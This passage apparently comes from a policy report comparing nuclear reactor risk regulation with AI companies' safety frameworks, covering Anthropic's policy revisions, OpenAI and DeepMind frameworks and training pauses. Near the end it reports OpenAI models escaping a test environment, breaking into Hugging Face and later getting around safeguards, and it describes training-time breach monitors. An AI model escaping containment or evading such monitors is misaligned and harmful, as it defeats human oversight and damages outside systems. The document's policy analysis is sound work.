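| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core survives | 99 in 100,000 |
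| Fails | Holds | Core melts, little escapes | 9 in 1 million |
| Fails | Fails | Large release | 1 in 1 million |

The chance of a meltdown from a burst pipe is the sum of the last two rows, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Analysts repeat this calculation for every initial failure they can think of and add up the results.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of backup systems understates the risk if their failures share a cause. If two backup pumps each fail 1 time in 100 for unrelated reasons, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something that disables both, such as the same maintenance mistake, they fail together about 1 time in 1,000.

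### Early estimates and the people who distrusted them

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, originally relied on engineering judgement. Its engineers listed "credible" accidents and required each design to withstand them with a wide margin. They also required several independent barriers against a release of radioactive material, a principle called defence in depth.

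The AEC's 1957 report WASH-740 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that some of the experts consulted refused to say how likely such an accident was, because giving a number would suggest that somebody could know it. A 1965 update estimated even worse consequences because reactors had grown larger. A contractor used operating records to put the chance of a major accident at no more than 1 in 500 a year. A second method, based partly on judgement, gave between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC did not publish the update.

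*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how reactor manufacturers' figures added to the distrust. General Electric calculated that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC adviser, called this "nonsense". Other experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Hanauer doubted that analysts had thought of every way a reactor could fail, or had enough data on the ways they knew about. His objections were sound, though professional status may also have played a part, since probabilities would have displaced the judgement of engineers like him.

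The AEC changed course under outside pressure. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked for the unpublished update, and the agency refused but promised a new study. A court then ordered the AEC to consider more hazards in its environmental reviews, and the Environmental Protection Agency asked why it dismissed the worst accidents as too unlikely to count. In 1972 Hanauer himself helped recruit Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to lead the study.

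James Ramey, an AEC commissioner and passionate supporter of nuclear power, resisted for the opposite reason. He feared the publicity if the study estimated how many people an accident would kill, and first wanted convincing estimates of how likely an accident was. The industry asked why anyone should study the consequences of such unlikely accidents.

The study took about 60 people three years and cost $4 million, and it examined only two reactors in detail. The AEC paid for a numerical risk estimate because senators, courts and rival agencies no longer accepted its word, not to save labour. This is largely what Porter's thesis would predict.

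### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that meant one meltdown every 200 years on average. Regulators had thought of a major accident as a one-in-a-million event. But the team also concluded that most meltdowns would kill few people or none, because little radioactive material would escape.

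The study's summary emphasised the reassuring findings. It put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year, and said that 100 reactors were no more likely to kill 1,000 people than a falling meteor was. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident and left out later cancers. The summary put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

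The Atomic Energy Commission's own regulatory staff had recorded reservations about the method in the agency's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974). The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed nuclear power, published a longer attack, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). After Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, complained that the study's summary was misleading, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

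Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but found that the study greatly understated its uncertainties. They could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low. Sparse data and a weak treatment of failures with shared causes could have made it too low, but it could also have been too high because the study gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed.

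They also pointed out that no analyst can prove that an event tree or fault tree is complete. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was far below the limit set by experience. Lewis agreed with an interviewer on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the findings might be right even though no one could measure whether they were.

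The power companies' research institute disagreed, arguing in its reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that the study had probably overstated the risk and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. But in the same statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie 1979), the NRC supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the method to compare designs or rank accidents, but could not base a decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

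### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. The containment held in most of the radioactive material.

Rasmussen's team had not described this sequence of failures or studied this make of reactor. But they had ranked small leaks and human error among the main sources of risk while regulators worried mostly about large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding.

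The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers better than its probabilities. By then, American plants had run for a combined 400 or 500 years, so at the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year, there was only about a 2% chance that a core would have melted. A single accident is too little evidence to establish the true rate, but it didn't confirm the estimate.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island discredited the engineers' list of credible accidents, which helped a rival method, probabilistic risk assessment, that the NRC had partly disowned that January. The agency's expert advisory committee asked for numerical safety goals that May, and a presidential commission later told the NRC to explain its safety objectives better.

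### The 1986 goals

The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes first proposals that differed widely. The advisory committee used coal as its standard. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear power, with a target below 2. Chauncey Starr of the power companies' institute suggested an upper limit on individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a design target 10,000 times lower. The committee described the choice of criteria as mainly social and political.

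After a two-year trial, the Commission adopted two goals in August 1986:

- For an average person within 1 mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first goal, 0.1% of that risk, was 1 in 2 million per year. About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer each year, so the second goal, also set at 0.1%, was 1 in 500,000 per year.

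These figures, which some proposals would carry over to AI, are hard to use day to day because they depend on the weather and how fast people evacuate. The NRC's staff therefore mostly use a proxy, the chance of severe damage to the reactor core, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A group of 100 reactors that only just met it would have about one case of core damage per century.

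A second benchmark is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a large release before neighbours can evacuate. A plant that meets it also meets the goal for prompt deaths if the average person within a mile would have no more than a 5% chance of dying in such a release, since 5% of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 2 million.

The goals limit the risk to each person, so they don't depend on how many people live nearby. A reactor beside a city could kill far more people than a remote one and still meet both goals. The goals also leave out the loss of land to contamination. The NRC discussed adding it after Chernobyl in 1986 and again after Fukushima in 2011, but never did.

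### Why the goals did not become limits

In 1990 the NRC said that the plants it had sampled appeared to do better than the health goals required, but that the risk estimates were still too uncertain to use as licensing standards. American law requires "adequate protection" of the public, a term that Congress left undefined. The NRC presumes that a plant provides this protection if it complies with the detailed regulations. It uses the goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough for reactors in general.

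The risk of legal challenges probably mattered too. During the trial period, the Commission barred parties from litigating the goals in its hearings. If licences had required plants to meet a numerical goal, opponents could have disputed every failure rate used to estimate a plant's risk, and a plant could have been in breach of the law as soon as an analyst revised an estimate.

The Commission also had trouble writing a simple limit. Its 1986 policy suggested that the chance of a "large release" should be below 1 in a million per year, but did not define the term. The staff tried for years to define it, then concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The Commission abandoned the attempt in 1993.

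The nuclear industry did not want binding numbers either. Its trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed its own safety goals in 1981 but opposed making risk assessment a licensing condition for individual plants.

### How risk figures entered regulation

In 1988 the NRC asked every operator to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used a risk assessment. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of the method in all regulatory matters, as far as the data allowed and as a complement to defence in depth. Regulatory Guide 1.174, published in 1998, explained how operators could use risk estimates to justify changes to their licences.

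Suppose an operator wants permission to keep a backup generator out of service for longer repairs. The plant's estimated chance of core damage is 3 in 100,000 a year, and the change would add 1 in 2 million. The guide treats any increase below 1 in a million as very small, so the NRC would normally consider the request. If the increase were between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the NRC would normally consider it only if the plant's total stayed below 1 in 10,000. It would not normally consider an increase above 1 in 100,000. The operator must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and independent barriers, so meeting the numbers does not guarantee approval.

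Risk estimates also limit what the NRC can require of existing plants. To make a plant add equipment beyond what is needed for adequate protection, the NRC must show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. It usually measures that gain by the reduction in core-damage risk.

The industry had good reason to welcome figures used in this way. An operator could use them to get relief from an old requirement or avoid a new one, without its licence depending on a numerical test.

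Critics replied that the estimates were too unstable for this purpose. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) points to two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, that share a design and an owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, then revised the figure to twice as likely. The revision may have corrected mistakes in the first figure. But if new calculations can change the comparison more than sixfold, an operator seeking a concession has plenty of room to manipulate the estimates.

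### Dutch limits and British bands

The Netherlands put its numerical safety goals into law. A nuclear plant may not get a licence if accidents there would give a person nearby more than a 1 in a million chance of dying each year, including from later cancers. The limits are disproportionately stricter for larger accidents. An accident that promptly kills at least 10 people may have a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 a year, but for 100 deaths the limit is 1 in 10 million, a hundred times lower for ten times as many deaths.

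The Dutch developed these criteria in the 1980s, largely to decide how close to a chemical plant people could live. The individual limit became binding for chemical sites in 2004, four years after an explosion at a fireworks depot in Enschede killed 23 people. Because consultants could reach different results for the same site, the government also prescribed the software for the calculation. This means sites are treated consistently, but any error in the program affects all of them.

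Britain adopted three bands of risk instead of a single limit. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the Health and Safety Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988. It described a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator must reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

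| | Yearly risk of death to an individual | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 2 million (prompt), 1 in 500,000 (cancer) | An aim for the regulations as a whole |
| Netherlands | 1 in 1 million | A legal limit |
| Britain | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | Intolerable above the first; further reductions required between the two |

A plant with a risk of 1 in 50,000 would be illegal in the Netherlands. In Britain it could operate if the owner showed that the cost of further improvements would be far out of proportion to the safety they added. The British system is less sensitive to small errors in the estimate, because little changes when a risk moves from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 60,000. But it depends heavily on inspectors' judgement of what is reasonable.

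The Dutch had practical reasons to accept a binding numerical limit on risk. Their country is crowded and has many hazardous sites, and planners needed a line on a map showing where people could build houses. Only one nuclear power station operates there, so the limit has mostly applied to chemical sites.

### Fukushima and what anyone can validate

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Emergency generators started as planned, but a tsunami then flooded them, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner had prepared for waves of about 6 metres, and this one was more than twice as high. Japanese risk studies had mostly left out tsunamis, although the owner's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of this size was possible. The reviewers of 1978 had warned about this kind of incomplete analysis. Most risk assessments also considered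 one reactor at a time, so they would have missed the chance of a single wave disabling three.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total. If we count Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as the accidents that severely damaged a core, the rate is one accident in about 6,700 years of reactor operation. With only three events, the 95% range runs from about one in 2,300 years to one in 32,000 years. If we count damaged reactors instead of accidents, there were five, or one in 4,000 years.

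This record is consistent with the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year, which implies about a one-in-three chance of three or more accidents by now. Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 implies a chance of about 8%, so it looks somewhat low for the world as a whole, though he studied only American reactors. The old assumption of one in a million is no longer believable as a worldwide average.

Simple averages have also predicted accidents poorly. Daniel Ford, a critic of the industry quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *The risks of nuclear power*, wrote in 1982 that, based on the numbers, another major accident could be expected in about three years. Chernobyl came four years later, but at that rate several more should have occurred before Fukushima. Plants also change after each accident, so the worldwide average partly reflects how they were before those changes.

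Engineers can check many of the inputs to a risk estimate. Pumps fail and plants lose outside power often enough for engineers to measure how frequently these events occur, and the NRC studies real incidents to estimate how close each came to damaging the core. A ranking of weak points can also be useful, as it was at Three Mile Island, even when the estimate of total risk is wrong.

Operating experience can't confirm a particular design's estimated accident frequency in any reasonable time. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident, which ten reactors would need 3,000 years to accumulate. For a large release, with a limit of 1 in a million a year, it takes about 3 million reactor-years. An accident, however, can quickly discredit an estimate that was too low.

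### American rule changes from 2024 to 2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up licensing, and in May 2025 the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new reactors that took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Developers may apply under Part 53 or the older rules.

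Some commenters had called earlier drafts of the Part 53 rule too rigid. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the NRC changed a proposal on health objectives and expanded the language on alternative ways of assessing risk. The law firm Perkins Coie says the rule still requires risk-based performance objectives. But developers can use measures tailored to their own designs, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute.

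This flexibility has a technical reason, since "core melt" means little for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. But while outsiders can compare two conventional reactors by their core-damage estimates, they will find it harder to compare new designs that use different measures. New designs also have the shortest operating records, so there is less evidence to check their developers' numbers against.

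## AI companies' own safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have even less of a record to work from than the designers of new reactors. No model has yet caused the mass harm the companies worry about, and newer models replace each one within months. Still, since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on testing models for dangerous abilities and on the safeguards those abilities require.

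Most frameworks depend on capability thresholds. These are levels of model ability, such as being able to help a science graduate make a biological weapon, at which the company should add stronger safeguards or stop. The NRC's safety goals, by contrast, were risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. A company can test a model's abilities more easily than it can estimate the chance of a disaster, but those abilities are only a proxy for the danger.

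An AI company writes the safety framework for its own models, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can revise the text. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish a framework, but leave most of these decisions to the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, set safety goals for reactors that other organizations operated.

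### The if-then policy of 2023

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later described it as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

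Each set of safeguards had a number, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. The models of 2023 needed ASL-2, and a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and expected to define them later. If the safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause.

The policy also set numerical requirements, which the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records. Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months, and whenever there was a fourfold increase in effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The tests also had to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level.

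Suppose a model trained with 10 units of effective compute passes the tests. With a sixfold buffer, dangerous abilities should not appear below about 60 units. Anthropic would test again at 40, so the model could not become dangerous between tests, as long as the buffer really was that large.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted several lapses (Anthropic 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not confidently predict abilities that far ahead. The company judged that the lapses had posed at most minimal risk.

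Version 2.0, published at the same time, replaced several of the rules that Anthropic had failed to meet. It extended the testing interval from three months to six because, Anthropic said, the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. It also dropped the sixfold buffer and replaced tests chosen in advance with a written case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic argued that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This was a respectable reason, and the NRC had kept its risk estimates out of licensing on similar grounds, because they were too uncertain. But the change moved the decision from a fixed procedure to the judgement of experts who worked for Anthropic.

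### ASL-3 and the threshold after it

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it activated them because it could no longer rule that out. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The activation is the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. The company says that having to comply led it to build better classifiers than it otherwise would have.

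Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the requirement in version 2.2, which no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic explained that the main biological danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft. That may well be right, but Anthropic was able to revise its own rule shortly before the release, which a transplant hospital could not have done with the score used to allocate livers.

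The next threshold, for AI research, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the threshold.

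### Version 3.0

The earlier text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language and the pause it implied.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to report on its models' risks. It recommends that any developer whose models cross a threshold should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic aims to meet these industry recommendations but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

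The Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of two new kinds of document that accompany the policy, lists goals that Anthropic calls public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to find weaknesses in its biological-weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, chose the comparison and graded the result, but outsiders can at least hold it to a dated goal with a stated test.

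Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers abilities, safeguards and overall risk, and explains why the company believes the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and a designated officer approve each report. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve it.

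Anthropic has described its risk reports as quantifying risk, but their main ratings are words. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report disclosed a gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had overlooked for eleven months. It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Readers cannot tell from the word "low" whether a model would violate such a limit, or whether other readers understand the word the same way.

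The policy has changed four more times since February. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, keeps the structure of version 3.0. The table shows how much the main rules had changed by then.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Tests at each fourfold rise in effective compute, or every three months | Tests at each fourfold rise, or every six months | A Risk Report every three to six months |
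| Evidence | Tests chosen in advance, with a sixfold buffer | A written case that the model is far enough from the threshold | An assessment of abilities, safeguards and overall risk |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, except in an "extreme emergency" | Pause, unless a rival is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | A required delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |

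### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were harmless. But passing those tests did not show that a model could help someone make a weapon in practice. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and the trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

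Anthropic also could not meet the highest safety levels alone. RAND, a research institute, has defined a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, but it says meeting that standard is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it said this would have defeated their purpose.

Anthropic's main argument is that if one company stops to build safeguards and the others do not, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the company that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. A rule that bound all transplant hospitals solved a similar problem among them, and Anthropic thinks its recommendations would also work best if outside bodies applied them to every leading developer.

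The competitor argument against pausing depends on whether a careful leading company makes the rest of the industry safer. Anthropic can cite classifiers and frameworks that rivals copied as evidence that it does. But almost any company could use the same reasoning to avoid almost any pause, because each can regard itself as more careful than some competitor.

### The incentive not to declare

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports another justification for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This might mislead the public about the risk.

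AI companies have an incentive to misreport, as German transplant hospitals did, but they have less need to falsify anything. When the evidence is ambiguous, they can conclude in good faith that a model has not yet reached the capability threshold.

Version 3.0 reduces this incentive by weakening the consequences of declaring that a threshold has been crossed. That should make reports more honest, but it also means that crossing a threshold does little to slow a company down. The alternative is to keep the consequences and let someone outside the company decide whether they apply. Nobody had set up a body to do this by February 2026, although Anthropic could have promised to accept an outside evaluator's verdict.

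### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The natural reading of the old text supports this complaint.

Williams and Freund reply that the promise was always conditional. Even the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Williams and Freund also say Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct people who thought so.

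The new text also changes Anthropic's default. Previously, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements might lead to the same result, but the burden of proof has shifted from Anthropic, which had to justify relaxing its safeguards, to its critics, who have to show that it should do more.

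Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that the company would not keep. They still expect the loss of the pause commitment to matter, because breaking it would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a Risk Report that admits to an unacceptable risk and justifies the release anyway will not cause the same outcry. They also worry that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will treat the change as an excuse.

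In the terms used for parole and bail, the 2023 policy was presumptive, while version 3.0 is mostly advisory on the question of pausing.

### A threshold met by forecast

Only one threshold in version 3.4, the one for automated research, has a numerical definition. Anthropic meets it if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is plausibly the main reason that AI progress has doubled in speed.

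Doubling means as much progress in one year as the earlier trend would have produced in two. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, the threshold would be 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised the definition repeatedly. The July version excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it by as much. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

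In its August 2026 report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An earlier review, *METR's Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), had concluded that the first report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

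*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. If normal growth is ninefold, that means about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2, and nobody can measure progress in AI precisely enough to tell these apart. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the line by then. When measurement is this rough, applying a precise cut-off still requires judgement.

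On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Counting forecasts makes sense because a company that waits for a trend to show up in test results will learn of an acceleration only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic acknowledged that it had missed an acceleration this way before.

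The declaration appeared in an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic may have made the disclosure more because of liability than because of its safety policy. The filing also shows that Anthropic was willing to declare a threshold once it no longer had to pause.

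The declaration mostly leads to more safety work. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It must delay only if it has clear evidence either that no competitor will soon reach the same point, or that every competitor that will can make strong arguments for safety. According to its chief executive, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first condition probably fails.

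### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, was originally close to a mechanical rule. Staff used their judgement to rate each model low, medium, high or critical for several dangers, but the consequences of each rating were fixed. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, and would not continue to develop one that still rated critical.

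The April 2025 version kept only the high and critical levels. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no acceptable probability for it. An internal group of safety staff makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

That version also added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

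Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a third version in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels" for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a written argument that the safeguards are adequate before releasing the model. For the AI research levels, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company. Since February 2025 the framework has described some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether others do.

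All three companies therefore made some of their promises depend on their rivals' actions, and Anthropic was the last to do so prominently. Such promises can support one another while every company keeps them, but if one company retreats, the other two have a reason to follow.

### The grades of December 2025

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve companies with ordinary practice in other dangerous industries. They graded each framework on 65 criteria covering how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

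Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. The graders found that almost no company stated how much risk it would accept as a probability and a severity, as the NRC and the Dutch government had done for reactors. Most also did not specify the level of ability at which they would stop development. A likely reason for not stating a risk tolerance is that nobody knows how to estimate the probabilities. A stated tolerance would also give critics and courts a figure to use against the company.

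xAI came closest to a numerical rule. Under its August 2025 framework, it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons. Anyone with the list of questions could apply that rule. But the number is a proxy that says little about the chance of a disaster, since a model could refuse 96% of the questions and still give real help with the rest. The company also chooses the questions and could train the model to refuse those in particular.

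The grading soon became outdated. Anthropic received the top score, 35%, but less than three months later it dropped the implied pause from its framework.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over the next few weeks OpenAI stopped several kinds of work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes most of them, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports another in September.

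| When | What OpenAI stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July breach | Research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet | The breach |
| From 7 August | Some work on Astra, an unreleased model | Tests that could not rule out the critical level for cyberattacks |
| Two weeks, reported on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Both, by OpenAI's account |
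| Still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Both, by OpenAI's account |
| September | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet |

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. An escape during this stage worried OpenAI because the model gets many chances to act.

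A threshold written in advance clearly played a part in OpenAI's decision to slow work on its Astra model. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that OpenAI slowed the work because it "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached the critical level, the highest in its framework, so it acted without waiting for proof. The Hugging Face breach alone would not explain why OpenAI slowed Astra, which had taken no part in it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing progress on one of its models because of its hacking ability.

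OpenAI did not fully apply its framework's rule, which committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It let Astra training and tests continue wherever they met its new security requirements. Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra had reached the critical level, while OpenAI wrote that it "may" have. If OpenAI's account is correct, the framework did not yet require a halt, and the company chose to stop some work as a precaution.

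The breach better explains the rest. OpenAI's first stoppage followed it immediately, before the Astra finding, and the September delay followed another escape. The critical threshold was about what a model could do to well-defended targets, and OpenAI had no threshold for a model that broke out of a test, which is what happened. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though a company has some reason to present a response to an accident as foresight. In its own post, it listed the breach first among the developments that made the work urgent.

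OpenAI's managers also decided how long each pause should last. They wanted more evidence that the models behaved as intended before restarting the largest run, but they did not publish a score that would be sufficient. The evidence suggests that the threshold drew attention to Astra, but that the breach and the later escape caused much of the stopping, and that managers' judgement determined how much work stopped and when it resumed.

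OpenAI adopted one nearly mechanical rule at a much lower level. Automated systems now monitor its stronger models during training and tests that involve tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

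This rule works because the event is specific, the pause affects one activity, and doubt is enough to trigger the pause. Doubt about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can last for months, and a company that stops may lose its position in the industry. OpenAI's engineers can also find out afterwards whether an alarm was false and use that to improve the monitors. A company that decides not to train a model gets no comparable feedback.

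Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI will revise its Preparedness Framework. Like Anthropic, OpenAI decided to change its scale after reaching the top of it. The case for revision was strong, because the existing framework applied its strictest safeguards to selected work and the July breach showed that testing could be dangerous too. But the change also means that neither company has kept its highest threshold unchanged long enough for anyone to see the rule applied as written.

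### Anthropic's delay in November

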